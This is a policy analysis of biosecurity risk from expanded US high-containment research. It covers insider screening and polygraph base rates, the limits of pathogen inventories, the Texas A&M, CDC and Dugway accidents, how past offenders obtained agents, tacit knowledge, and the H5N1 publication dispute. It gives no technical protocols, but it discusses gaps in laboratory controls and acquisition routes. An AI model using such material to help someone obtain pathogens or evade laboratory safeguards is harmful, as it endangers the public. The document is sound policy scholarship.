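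Screening can still be useful despite the base-rate problem. If an employer removed everyone whom the invented test flagged, it would eliminate 90 per cent of its insider risk and lose 1 per cent of its staff. Many people would accept that trade if the danger were an engineered epidemic. With the strict polygraph, however, the employer would lose 16 per cent of its staff to remove 80 per cent of the risk, and many of those people would be hard to replace. Whether that loss is justified depends on how bad an attack could be. One of Culp's better points is his complaint that neither NSABB nor the National Research Council had considered mass casualties when they weighed the harm to innocent scientists.

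### What the 2009 reviews found

NSABB listed the qualities it wanted in people with access, including emotional stability, sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion. It then looked for ways to measure them. Some were very hard to measure objectively, and nobody had shown that people with these qualities were less likely to be a threat. There was also no objective rule for deciding from an assessment whether someone was reliable.

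Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but NSABB thought that identifying malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. The National Research Council cited a research review that found mental illness no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population, so even a perfect test for it would miss most such attackers. Most of the terrorists studied belonged to groups, so the finding may not apply to a lone scientist with a grudge.

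"Integrity tests", which ask about honesty and past misconduct, have a better record, predicting ordinary workplace theft and poor performance reasonably well. But no research had linked their results to espionage or similar offences, and someone willing to help steal a computer may well refuse to help steal anthrax.

Credit checks can reveal debt that might make a person open to bribery, but graduate students commonly have large debts, and there is no obvious level at which to refuse someone. Spies' motives also change over time. The National Research Council cites a study of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the only motive for 74 per cent of those who started in the 1980s, but for only 7 per cent of those who started in 1990 or later. That 7 per cent was one person, so the later figure is unreliable, but a check designed around the spies of the 1980s could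 easily have missed later ones.

NSABB did not think the burden of a national reliability programme was justified, because there was "insufficient evidence" that such programmes reduce insider risk. It recommended strengthening the security risk assessment instead, for example by adding suspected domestic terrorism to the grounds for refusal. The National Research Council wanted to keep the assessment but let appeals, which at that time could correct only factual errors, also consider the circumstances of an offence. It rejected polygraphs for security screening. GAO, which reported the same year, knew of no evaluation of whether assessing and monitoring staff worked.

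These findings show that the benefits were unproven in 2009, but not that there were none. NSABB also lacked some important evidence, since it had received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation revealed about personnel reliability, and a detailed review of Ivins's psychiatric history came only later.

### The case that Ivins was detectable

A federal judge authorised that review, which six psychiatrists and three other experts carried out. According to Culp, they concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated -- and prevented". Over the previous 20 years Ivins had repeatedly committed burglary without being caught, and he had told only his psychiatrists. He had repeatedly signed forms allowing the Army to read his psychiatric records, but it did not. The experts thought anyone who had read the records would have kept him away from anthrax long before 2001.

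The strongest evidence for more intrusive checks is that Ivins's records already contained admissions of serious crimes, so identifying him as a risk would not have required a psychological test to predict his behaviour. The security risk assessment would have missed these crimes because he had never been caught.

But the experts read the file of one man whom the FBI had already accused, and their review does not show how many harmless scientists have files that would look alarming in hindsight. Reading everyone's records might also change what the records contain, because a scientist who knows that an employer will see the notes has a reason to tell a psychiatrist less or to avoid treatment.

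### Measures that work without prediction

Some controls, such as deterrence, could reduce misuse even if nobody can tell in advance who is dangerous. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs, whether or not they work, may discourage risky people from applying or lead employees to confess to violations they expect the test to reveal. Culp objected that the Council did not try to estimate the size of this effect. People deterred from applying never appear in the refusal figures, so the effect would be difficult to measure.

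Reporting by colleagues has more research behind it. Case studies of spies, terrorists and workplace killers suggest that attacks are rarely spontaneous and that most attackers give signs as they move from an idea to an act, although untrained colleagues are likely to miss them. Ivins told a co-worker about his paranoid thoughts months before the letters. Both 2009 reviews therefore put the most emphasis on a "culture of responsibility", in which people watch out for one another and managers pay attention.

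These case studies trace the earlier behaviour of people who did harm, so they provide little evidence about how many others show the same signs and never hurt anyone. The base-rate problem also applies here, but it matters less because the response can be gentle. NSABB expected that most worrying behaviour would be the temporary result of something like a divorce or a bereavement. A few weeks without access to pathogens harms an innocent person much less than a permanent ban, so a laboratory can tolerate many more false alarms.

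Requiring people to report concerns is easier than getting them to do it. NSABB noted that junior researchers may be reluctant to report a senior scientist, and the most skilled insiders will often be senior. People also keep quiet about their own problems if they expect to lose their careers. The National Research Council described a system run by the American airline pilots' union to deal with this, in which trained volunteers talk to pilots whose colleagues think they should not be flying. The volunteers keep no written records and never represent the pilots to management. Airlines support the system because it lowers their costs. However, it was built for safety, and confidentiality is harder to promise when the concern is a possible crime.

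Culp pointed out that the reviewers had little evidence for their preferred remedy either. They declined to recommend psychological tests because nobody had shown that the tests worked, but recommended a culture of responsibility based on expert opinion and research from other fields. Its low cost is a fair reason to try it, but doesn't show that it works.

A two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person to be present during sensitive work, does not depend on anyone noticing distress. It would have made it harder for Ivins to work unobserved late at night, as the FBI believed he did. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued that omitting the rule, video monitoring and psychological assessments from the 2012 regulations would be a failure to learn from the anthrax letters. Researchers were much less supportive of the rule. *Public Consultation on Personnel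 Reliability*, Imperiale's presentation on NSABB's 2009 consultation, listed a "general lack of support" for it among the themes. The rule also has limits in a microbiology laboratory, because an insider needs to take only a tiny sample and can grow more elsewhere.

### The comparison with nuclear work

People who work with nuclear weapons are under much closer supervision. Culp lists random drug and alcohol tests, observation of off-duty behaviour, annual psychological assessments and compulsory access to mental health records. According to a 2009 report he cites from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, staff in the nuclear weapons complex and in electronic intelligence widely accept "extremely intrusive monitoring".

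That is evidence that such programmes are tolerable, at least to the people who chose to work under them, but not that they catch insiders. Nuclear programmes face the same base-rate problem, and attempts at misuse are too rare to compare sites with and without the checks. The Energy Department requested the polygraph study behind the example above after introducing polygraphs for some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, and the study's findings were unfavourable.

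NSABB argued that nuclear methods would work poorly in biology. Nuclear material comes in discrete quantities that guards can count, while a pathogen reproduces and usually also exists in nature. Nuclear research was secret from the start, but most work with select agents takes place in the open, much of it at universities. The difficulty of counting pathogens is a weak reason to screen people less, because when locks and inventories can do less, the trustworthiness of the people handling the material matters more. Some microbiologists already work under nuclear-style rules. According to Culp, the Army gives its own microbiologists periodic random drug tests, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research, requires annual psychological assessments.

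### Recruitment and morale

The main objection to such rules at universities is that they would drive good scientists away. NSABB feared that talented young researchers would choose fields with less regulation and that some research would move abroad, leaving the country with fewer vaccines and treatments. It also worried that heavy security would isolate the researchers working under it from other scientists and so increase the insider threat. Scientists at military laboratories told GAO that intrusive programmes damage morale by treating everyone as untrustworthy.

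These drawbacks are plausible, but there is about as little evidence for them as for the benefits. Culp found hardly any sign that infectious disease research had suffered a "brain drain", or that decades of restrictions had made it much harder to recruit nuclear weapons scientists. The National Research Council considered whether people who resent a screening process might later turn against their employer, and found no clear evidence that screening affects the behaviour of those who pass. GAO thought it was possible to calculate the financial costs but not the effect on scientists' output.

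Screening can also make an institution complacent. The National Research Council cites a warning from industrial psychologists that if a company starts testing applicants for honesty, it may switch off its security cameras and end up with more theft than before. A laboratory that trusts its background checks too much could make a similar mistake.

### How much growth screening can offset

If the number of people with access grows by 24 per cent, as it did between 2004 and 2008, screening has to stop about 19 per cent of attacks to offset the growth. If the number doubles, screening has to stop half, and if it triples, two-thirds.

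The refusals alone probably fall short even of the first figure. After successful appeals, about 170 of the 31,349 applications up to 2009 were refused. To offset growth of 24 per cent, the people refused would have to be roughly 45 times as likely to attack as the people approved. That is conceivable for a suspected terrorist but very unlikely for someone refused because of an old conviction or their nationality. Any larger effect would have to come from people who never applied, whom nobody has counted.

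The security risk assessment was already in force in 2004, so unless it improved over the next four years, it cannot have offset much of the growth in the number of people with access during that period. It is more relevant to the unrecorded growth between 2001 and 2004. The Tier 1 rules arrived in 2012, when the number of people with access was already below its 2009 peak or soon would be.

Background checks, attentive colleagues and limits on working alone could plausibly reduce the risk by a fifth together. Relying on them to offset a doubling of the risk would be much riskier, because they would have to stop half of all attacks, and nobody has shown that they stop any particular share. They are also weakest against skilled, respected scientists with no criminal record, the insiders most able to cause mass casualties.

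## How more laboratories and shipments affect theft and loss

Screening cannot reliably identify a dangerous insider, so a laboratory might instead track its material by listing every sample, checking the list regularly and investigating when something is missing. Nuclear security depends heavily on this kind of accounting, but it works much less well for living organisms.

### Why living material is hard to account for

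Nuclear material can be tracked by weight, although the measurements are never exact and a large plant that processes plutonium always has some unexplained difference between its records and its stock. A small sample of plutonium can't be grown into a larger one, so a thief who wants a bomb must take kilograms of it. The accounts only need to be precise enough to show a loss of that size.

With bacteria and viruses, a thief needs very little and the counts are much less precise. GAO explains that the number of organisms in a container keeps changing as some multiply and others die. A single millilitre can contain billions, and the methods for counting them are inaccurate. Laboratories therefore cannot know exactly how many organisms they hold, and a small removal can go unnoticed because it falls within the normal counting error. GAO concluded that completely effective inventory control was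 impossible with 2009 technology. It recommended that the health and agriculture departments develop better controls, and both agreed.

Inventories still have some value. A list of containers can show that a whole vial is missing, and a laboratory that keeps poor records probably has other problems. CDC inspectors spent two weeks at the Army's infectious disease institute in September 2008, and CDC believed that their findings on its inventory records contributed to the Defense Department's decision to halt work there for a full review. But an inventory cannot rule out theft. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he removed spores from a flask in his own care, and no record revealed it.

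### What each new site adds

A new laboratory needs its own stock of the organism it studies, and a courier often delivers it from another laboratory. The sender usually keeps some, so there are then two stocks to secure. Cleaners, visitors and repair crews also enter the new site, and somebody may forget to lock its doors or freezers.

Extra stocks also make an attack harder to trace. After the anthrax letters, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the list the FBI received was probably incomplete, because laboratories did not yet have to register stocks they merely kept. Today's register is fuller, but investigators still have more suspects to rule out when 50 laboratories hold a strain than when five do, and a thief who knows this has less reason to fear being caught.

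The risk of theft by outsiders probably depends more on the number of institutions than on the number of laboratories. Ten laboratories in ten cities give burglars ten targets, each with its own security plan, instead of the single target they would be behind one guarded entrance. Between 2004 and 2008 the number of institutions with registered level-3 laboratories rose by 46 per cent, much less than the number of laboratories. If each institution faced the same small chance of a break-in, the expected number of break-ins rose by the same proportion, and by the end of 2024 it had fallen to slightly below its 2004 level.

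Transfers have declined even faster than the number of registered institutions. Regulators approved 463 transfers in 2015 and 231 in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, while the number of registered institutions fell from 291 to 230. Approved transfers per institution therefore fell from about 1.6 to 1.0. Not all transfers come from research programmes. Of those approved in 2024, 53 were imports and 22 followed the discovery of a select agent in a diagnostic sample at an unregistered laboratory.

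These figures leave out high-containment laboratories that hold no select agents. Intelligence officials told GAO that they would need to know where these laboratories are if there were another attack like the anthrax letters, because someone could take material from a registered laboratory and work on it in an unregistered one. Each new unregistered laboratory therefore adds a place where a thief with the right skills could use stolen material.

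### The official record

The law requires laboratories to report thefts, losses and releases of select agents. A theft is the unauthorised removal of an agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. A release means that someone at work may have been exposed, or that the agent got past the main barriers meant to contain it. News stories sometimes add the three together, giving an alarming total that consists mostly of possible exposures.

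The table covers nine of the 21 years from 2004 to 2024. The figures for the first period come from a study by CDC officials, which Morse and CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) summarise. The 2020 figures come from USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), and the 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program.

| Period | Thefts | Loss reports | Release reports | People with access | Loss reports per 10,000 people per year |
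|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 (seven years) | 0 | 88 | 639 | about 10,000 a year | about 13 |
| 2020 | 0 | 13 | 158 | – | – |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 | 8,902 | about 10 |

The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the earlier figures cover reports to CDC and the later ones include reports to both regulators. In 2024 there was about one loss report for every 26 registered institutions.

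Almost none of the 110 loss reports concerned material that had really gone missing:

- From 2004 to 2010 there was one confirmed loss, a fungus sample that disappeared in the post. The FBI concluded that it had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers in those years.
- In 2020, laboratory staff had destroyed nine of the 13 samples by mistake, using proper safety procedures, and had made accounting errors in the other four cases. The FBI found no link to a crime in any of them.
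- In 2024, eight of the nine reports came down to poor record-keeping, and the institution concerned recovered the material in the ninth case.

An earlier shipment came closer to being lost. In 2003, plague bacteria bound for the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology turned up in Belgium, where they were safely incinerated, according to Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007).

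Release reports provide little information about theft, and many are unrelated to defence research. Unregistered laboratories, most of them diagnostic, filed 190 of the 273 reports in 2024. Those 190 reports covered 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Nobody fell ill from a release that year. Between 2004 and 2010, 11 people caught infections linked to releases, but none died or infected anyone else.

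### How much the absence of thefts proves

The absence of reported thefts over nine years is only limited evidence that insider theft is rare. The years in the table with a known headcount add up to about 79,000 person-years of access. If insiders stole material at a rate of one theft per 100,000 person-years (the illustrative rate used earlier for attacks), the expected number of thefts would be 0.8, and there would be a 45 per cent chance of seeing none. The record is stronger evidence against rates above about 3.8 per 100,000, because the chance of seeing no thefts would then be below 5 per cent.

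That calculation assumes someone would notice every theft. A stolen vial might show up as a loss, and investigators would then have to decide whether it was a crime or a clerical mistake. If someone took a tiny amount and left the container on the shelf, probably no one would report it. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that people rarely steal whole containers, but poor evidence about smaller thefts.

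Reporting habits affect the numbers too. CDC received 16 reports of all kinds in 2004 and 269 in 2010. The CDC officials thought the increase probably reflected better guidance and outreach, which would mean that laboratories had failed to report many events in the early years. The counts therefore don't show that danger grew seventeenfold or that the early years were safe.

CDC continued to worry about the lack of reports. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered institutions reported no theft, loss or release, and CDC asked the health department's inspector general to look into it. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) describes a survey of 21 institutions. Seven had never reported an event, and the inspector general found no evidence that any of the 21 were hiding events. But the sample was small, and the investigators did not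 verify the answers. Eight institutions also said that fear of the consequences could discourage reporting.

### Three accidents

In three well-known failures, problems went unnoticed for a long time. There is no sign that anyone meant to cause harm in any of them.

In February 2006, a microbiologist at Texas A&M University who normally worked with tuberculosis helped with an experiment on *Brucella*, a select agent that causes fever and sometimes serious complications. She had no approval to work with it and no specific training. She became infected while cleaning equipment. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later but did not learn of the exposure. Doctors took about two months to diagnose her, and by then she was seriously ill.

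University officials knew about the diagnosis in April 2006 but did not report it, although the law required them to. A watchdog group came across the case by chance a year later, in documents it had obtained under the Texas freedom of information law. CDC then found that the university had also failed to report several other workers with raised antibody levels against the bacterium that causes Q fever. University officials argued that some of them might have been exposed elsewhere, but CDC disagreed. It suspended all the university's select agent work in June 2007, and the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine in February 2008. GAO blamed lax training and safety procedures, and a culture in which people were reluctant to be open about problems.

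CDC enforces the select agent rules, which cover anthrax. In June 2014, scientists in a high-containment laboratory on its Atlanta campus sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories there. They thought the bacteria were dead but had not checked adequately. About a week later, a staff member noticed bacteria growing on a plate left over from the experiment. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In its own review, CDC blamed the incident mainly on the lack of an approved written plan for the work.

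**Dugway Proving Ground**, an Army laboratory in Utah, supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores that were supposed to be dead, for work such as testing detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew bacteria from one of its samples and alerted the CDC. The Army's method of killing the spores had not always worked, and its tests had missed the spores that survived. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) reports a total of 575 shipments of live anthrax to eight countries over a decade. Smaller numbers given elsewhere usually count the laboratories that received the spores, many of which had more than one delivery.

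The Dugway case also shows a large gap in the official record. Dead spores are not a select agent, so laboratories could send them without the approval that live ones require. The study of 2004 to 2010 found only one lost package in 3,412 transfers, but for much of that time the Army was also shipping live anthrax that nobody had counted as a transfer. The 575 shipments average nearly 60 a year over the decade, or about one for every eight or nine transfers in the official count.

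### What accidents say about misuse

A laboratory accident should hardly change anyone's estimate of how many would-be attackers there are, because a laboratory full of well-meaning people can spill a sample or misjudge an experiment about as easily as one that employs an attacker. Critics who cite accidents as evidence that funded research will lead to bioterrorism don't account for this.

But someone who wants to do harm also needs an opportunity, and some accidents reveal one. At Texas A&M, the university's controls did not stop a scientist from gaining access to a select agent without approval. She was trusted and trying to help, but a malicious person could have used the same gap. Dugway mistakenly shipped live anthrax to laboratories that had no reason to guard it or to run background checks on the people who handled it. Deliberate misuse was unlikely because the recipients did not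 know the spores were alive, but their ignorance was not a reliable safeguard.

Accidents also show how long problems can go unnoticed or unreported. The mistake at CDC took about a week to discover, the infection at Texas A&M took more than a year to reach regulators, and the problem at Dugway lasted a decade. Nobody was trying very hard to hide these problems, although Texas A&M failed to report what it knew. Since a careful thief would try much harder, and regulators missed hundreds of shipments of live anthrax for ten years, their record of zero thefts is less reliable than it would otherwise seem.

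It is unclear how far this applies to other laboratories. GAO chose its cases because they were well documented and illustrated different risks, and it declined to generalise from them. Two of the three institutions here were large government organisations that had worked with dangerous pathogens long before 2001, so their failures cannot simply be blamed on inexperience. With more laboratories, the same kinds of mistake can happen in more places, but three cases are not enough to tell whether the new sites were worse run than the old ones.

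### Whether attackers could get pathogens elsewhere

People who think theft from funded laboratories matters little often argue that a determined attacker could get the material elsewhere. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, took this view in May 2009, concluding in a passage GAO quotes that nobody can prevent a determined adversary from obtaining very dangerous biological material, if not from military laboratories then from other sources. "The best we can do is to make it more ..." the panel wrote, and it urged the government to prepare to limit the effects of an attack.

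This reasoning about marginal risk also comes up in debates about AI models that anyone can download. Suppose three-quarters of the people who would steal a pathogen from a funded laboratory would otherwise get something equally dangerous elsewhere. Closing the laboratory would then prevent only a quarter of their attacks. The three-quarters figure is invented, and the true share depends on the organism and the attacker.

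Smallpox no longer circulates, and an international agreement allows only two facilities in the world to work with the virus. A theft from either would be a disaster, and a thief could not easily get the virus elsewhere. But the biodefence expansion did not add a third facility, so smallpox provides little evidence that the expansion was dangerous.

At the other extreme, many select agents occur naturally in the United States and elsewhere. Morse accepts that people with some microbiological training can isolate many of these, and that the regulations may therefore have limited benefit and may even create a false sense of security. Another laboratory stock of such an organism adds less risk than another stock of a rare one. Ebola falls in between, since scientists long considered it difficult to isolate from nature.

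Some organisms exist only because of research. Scientists recreated the 1918 influenza virus after it had vanished from nature, and the government then added the reconstructed virus to the select agent list in 2005. The argument that attackers could find an organism elsewhere fails for this virus because research created the stock. It also fails for strains that researchers have altered in ways not found in nature.

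### How past offenders got their material

If natural sources were an easy alternative, more offenders should have used them. The best-known cases involving bacteria point mostly to laboratories and suppliers.

| Case | Where the material came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee commune, Oregon, 1984 | A commercial supplier, through the commune's own medical laboratory | About 750 people fell ill after eating at restaurants |
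| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo, 1993 | Unclear, but the strain was one used in animal vaccines | The attack with anthrax harmed nobody |
| Larry Wayne Harris, Ohio, 1995 | A culture collection, which he deceived | Police recovered the plague bacteria unopened |
| Texas medical centre, 1996 | Very probably the laboratory's own collection | Twelve laboratory workers fell ill |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Very probably a laboratory's stock | Five people died |

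Harris had microbiology training and links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. As Morse recounts, he pretended to run a laboratory and ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies organisms to researchers. No law prevented him from having them. When they were slow to arrive, his complaints made the supplier's staff suspicious enough to call CDC. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and the case led to the first rules on transferring select agents.

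The offender is not known to have collected the culture from nature in any of the five cases. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists but still used a harmless strain. An organism that is available elsewhere may still be unavailable to a particular person who wants it.

Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and there are exceptions. Ricin, a select toxin, comes from a common plant, and US courts have convicted people with no connection to a research laboratory of possessing it. Today's attackers may also rely on laboratories less than the five cases suggest. At least two of the five offenders bought bacteria from a supplier, but the law has since made select agents much harder to buy, so a future offender might be more willing to try natural sources.

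The reply is weakest for insiders and stronger for a well-organised group that is prepared to spend years looking. Someone who works with a dangerous organism every day has no reason to search for it in the wild, and may attack only because the material is already within reach. The Defense Science Board was writing about determined adversaries, but an insider acting on a grudge may not be determined enough to start from nothing. The panel's own advice is based on the assumption that making access harder is worthwhile, and each additional stock makes access slightly easier.

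## How training and publication spread dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge spreads from funded laboratories through training and publication. Unlike a vial, this knowledge cannot be inventoried or returned. A limited number of people gain practical skills through training, and they keep those skills when they change jobs. Publication makes written results available to everyone at once, including people whom no laboratory would employ, and nobody can recall an article once others have copied it.

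The select agent rules do little to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading through training or publication. A microbiologist who moves to another field drops off the register but keeps their skills, and most of what scientists write about the listed organisms can circulate freely.

### Why laboratory skill is hard to pass on

Much of what a good laboratory worker knows never gets written down. An experienced technician may see that a culture looks wrong without being able to explain how. Scholars call this tacit knowledge. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have used the history of weapons programmes to argue that the need for it is a serious obstacle to making biological weapons.

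Their main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons program. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to the factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that was supposed to produce it. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, producing it took five years. The Kazakh staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions took three more years of testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon had the same problem when production moved to a new site.

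Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes individual skill from communal knowledge, which a team builds by working together and no member fully possesses. When the team breaks up, its members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. One defector or former employee therefore takes away much less than the programme's staff knew together.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a harmless strain of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, is the main example from outside government. Bleek calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive discovered so far in any non-state group. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the same management and organisational problems held back Aum, South Africa's smaller state programme and larger programmes. She added that secrecy makes these problems worse, because people hiding from the police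 cannot freely share information.

Aum is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. An attack with a vaccine strain would have failed however skilled the attackers were, so we can't cleanly tell whether the cult lacked skill or material. It may have chosen or settled for a harmless strain because it lacked expertise, but that is a guess about what its scientists knew.

The Soviet case is limited in a different way, because Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale and a lone attacker might settle for far less. If the FBI was right about Ivins, one trained man with an existing stock of spores killed five people without a factory or a team. The Soviet programme also succeeded eventually. The need for tacit knowledge delayed it by years, which is valuable when the police might find the attackers in the meantime, but less so against a patient government.

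In *Bioweapons proliferation*, a study of scientists from a Kazakh weapons facility, Vogel argued that existing accounts of tacit knowledge were too crude to assess the bioweapons threat or to design policies against it.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has published a sharper challenge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a documented procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose experimental failures that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse may not need it.

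These estimates rest mainly on the experience of SecureBio's own scientists, and the dispute is about which skills a particular attack requires. The barrier is low and falling if basic technique is enough, but high if the attacker has to adapt and troubleshoot, as the staff at Stepnogorsk did. The National Academies note that a pure culture is only the first step towards mass casualties, which suggests that the worst attacks require these harder skills.

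### What people take with them when they leave

If working with dangerous organisms takes tacit knowledge that is hard to pass on, leaked documents are less worrying because outsiders lack the skill to use them. People who already have the skill then account for more of the risk. Programmes that train scientists to work with these organisms add to that group, which is a reason to worry about how many people they train.

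The number of people who once had access keeps growing even when the official headcount falls. Suppose 9,000 people have access at any time and each keeps it for ten years. About 900 then leave every year, so after 20 years there are 18,000 former insiders, twice as many as current ones. The ten-year figure is only illustrative, but any realistic turnover would produce a large group of former insiders whom nobody monitors.

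Former insiders are less dangerous than current ones because they no longer have a stock of the organism, their skills get rusty, and they have lost the colleagues who knew what they didn't. Their skills matter most for organisms they could get from nature or from a less careful laboratory, and much less for something like smallpox.

Most general laboratory skill would exist without biodefence. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, nearly 15 times the number of people on the select agent register at the end of 2024. Security funding therefore adds little to the supply of ordinary laboratory skill, but it adds more to the supply of experience with particular dangerous pathogens, which few biology graduates ever handle.

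Governments have used foreign universities to acquire expertise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, written about five years after the anthrax letters, says that Iraq and South Africa recruited some of their brightest graduate students for their weapons programmes and sent them to Western universities for advanced study. Those students learned ordinary science in open departments, so screening people for access to select agents would probably not have stopped them. These examples show that training can spread a capability, but they provide little evidence about biodefence training in particular.

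The collapse of the Soviet Union tested on a much larger scale whether trained people sell what they know. Its weapons scientists lost their pay and status in the 1990s, and Western governments feared that hostile states or terrorists would hire them. Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, observed that it was poorly understood how such a "brain drain" might spread weapons knowledge. The United States responded by offering the scientists grants for peaceful research, on condition that they did not share weapons expertise. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* finds little evidence that they passed on their expertise and credits the condition with deterring them.

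No comparison group exists, so the scientists might have behaved just as well without the money. Secret consulting work would also be hard to detect. Still, the scientists had rare skills and a strong financial motive, and there is little sign of the feared trade, which suggests that misuse among former insiders is rare. The security funding was meant to reduce the risk of misuse, and it may well have done so by giving the scientists something to lose.

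### What publication adds

An article reaches people whom no training programme would admit, but it doesn't give them practical laboratory skills. A novice may be unable to use a result that a trained microbiologist could use immediately, so every person with the relevant training makes a dangerous publication slightly more dangerous. Because training and publication multiply each other's effects, an estimate that considers only one of them will be too low.

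Smith and Sandbrink note that scientists increasingly share step-by-step instructions and videos, which can reduce the tacit knowledge that a procedure requires. Revill and Jefferson (2023) similarly argue that information technology has partly eroded the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. A video conveys much less than watching someone work in person, but more than a printed methods section.

Scientists and the US government tried to deal with this mainly through self-regulation. In January 2003 a group of journal editors and publishers agreed that they should sometimes ask for changes to a paper, or refuse to publish it, if the potential harm outweighed the benefit. The following year a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily. The committee thought most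 such work should still go ahead in the open. The government created NSABB, the biosecurity board that later reviewed personnel screening, partly to advise on such cases.

### The H5N1 papers

NSABB faced its hardest case in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. NIAID funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

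The researchers claimed two main benefits. Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread easily among mammals, and the experiments gave governments a reason to take the possibility seriously. Health agencies could also look for the same genetic changes in samples from birds and people and act before a pandemic began.

In December 2011 NSABB recommended, for the first time, that journals publish a study's general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its members feared that a full account would help someone cause a pandemic. Other critics were at least as worried that a laboratory would release the virus by accident. Critics also doubted that the work would help surveillance, because many countries collected few samples and analysed them slowly, and because a virus might become transmissible through changes the research had not identified.

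Supporters of publication replied that health agencies could not look for changes they didn't know about, and that the countries where H5N1 was circulating had a right to results that might protect them. Leaving out the details made sense only if legitimate researchers could still get them, and nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay.

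NSABB looked at revised versions in March and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear, among other results, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board had heard new evidence about the benefits and risks. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication. Fouchier also had to obtain a Dutch export licence, which he applied for under protest. *Nature* published in May 2012 and *Science* in June. By then, influenza researchers had begun a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year, and the US government had issued new rules for funding such work.

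No publicly known attack has used either paper in the 14 years since. That is mild evidence that publication did less harm than its opponents feared, but deliberate pandemics would be so rare that 14 years without one were likely either way. The case more clearly shows the limits of reviewing research just before publication. By the time NSABB saw the manuscripts, the work was finished, several people knew the results and Fouchier had described them at a conference, so the only remaining choice was how much to print.

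Control at the point of publication has since become harder because many biologists now post preprints, papers put online before any journal has reviewed them. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis that found only 68 per cent of preprint servers screened papers at all before making them public. Screening standards can also shift in an emergency. The medical server medRxiv had turned away work on pathogens with pandemic potential, but it accepted studies of the Covid-19 virus because other researchers needed them quickly. Smith and Sandbrink therefore want researchers' projects to be assessed for misuse risk from the planning stage. They also suggest keeping risky data in repositories that check who is requesting access, as databases of patient records already do. That would answer one of the practical objections raised in 2012, although someone would still have to decide whom to trust with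 the data.

### PREDICT and DEEP VZN

The H5N1 researchers altered a known virus. A related dispute concerned programmes that search wild animals for unknown viruses, where the sensitive information was which natural viruses could cause a pandemic.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched PREDICT in 2009 and spent about $200 million on it over roughly a decade. The University of California, Davis, led the work. Field teams and laboratories in some 30 countries sampled bats, rodents, primates and people, and found around a thousand viruses. The programme also supported about 60 foreign laboratories and trained thousands of people, so it spread skill as well as information. USAID announced a successor, DEEP VZN, in October 2021. Washington State University was to lead it, with $125 million over five years. Researchers expected to collect more than 800,000 samples and find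 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses, and then identify the ones most dangerous to people and animals.

Supporters argued that most new epidemics come from animals, so governments should identify the pathogens animals carry before those pathogens infect people. They hoped to warn people in high-risk places and give vaccine developers a head start. They also argued that local laboratories would be better able to diagnose the next disease, even if the forecasts were wrong.

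Scientists criticised the programmes on two grounds. The first was value for money, an objection that would apply even if nobody misused the results. The virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* in 2018 that surveys of animal viruses would do little to predict pandemics, because there are so many viruses and so few cause outbreaks in people. They wanted the money spent on monitoring people who live and work near animals for infections.

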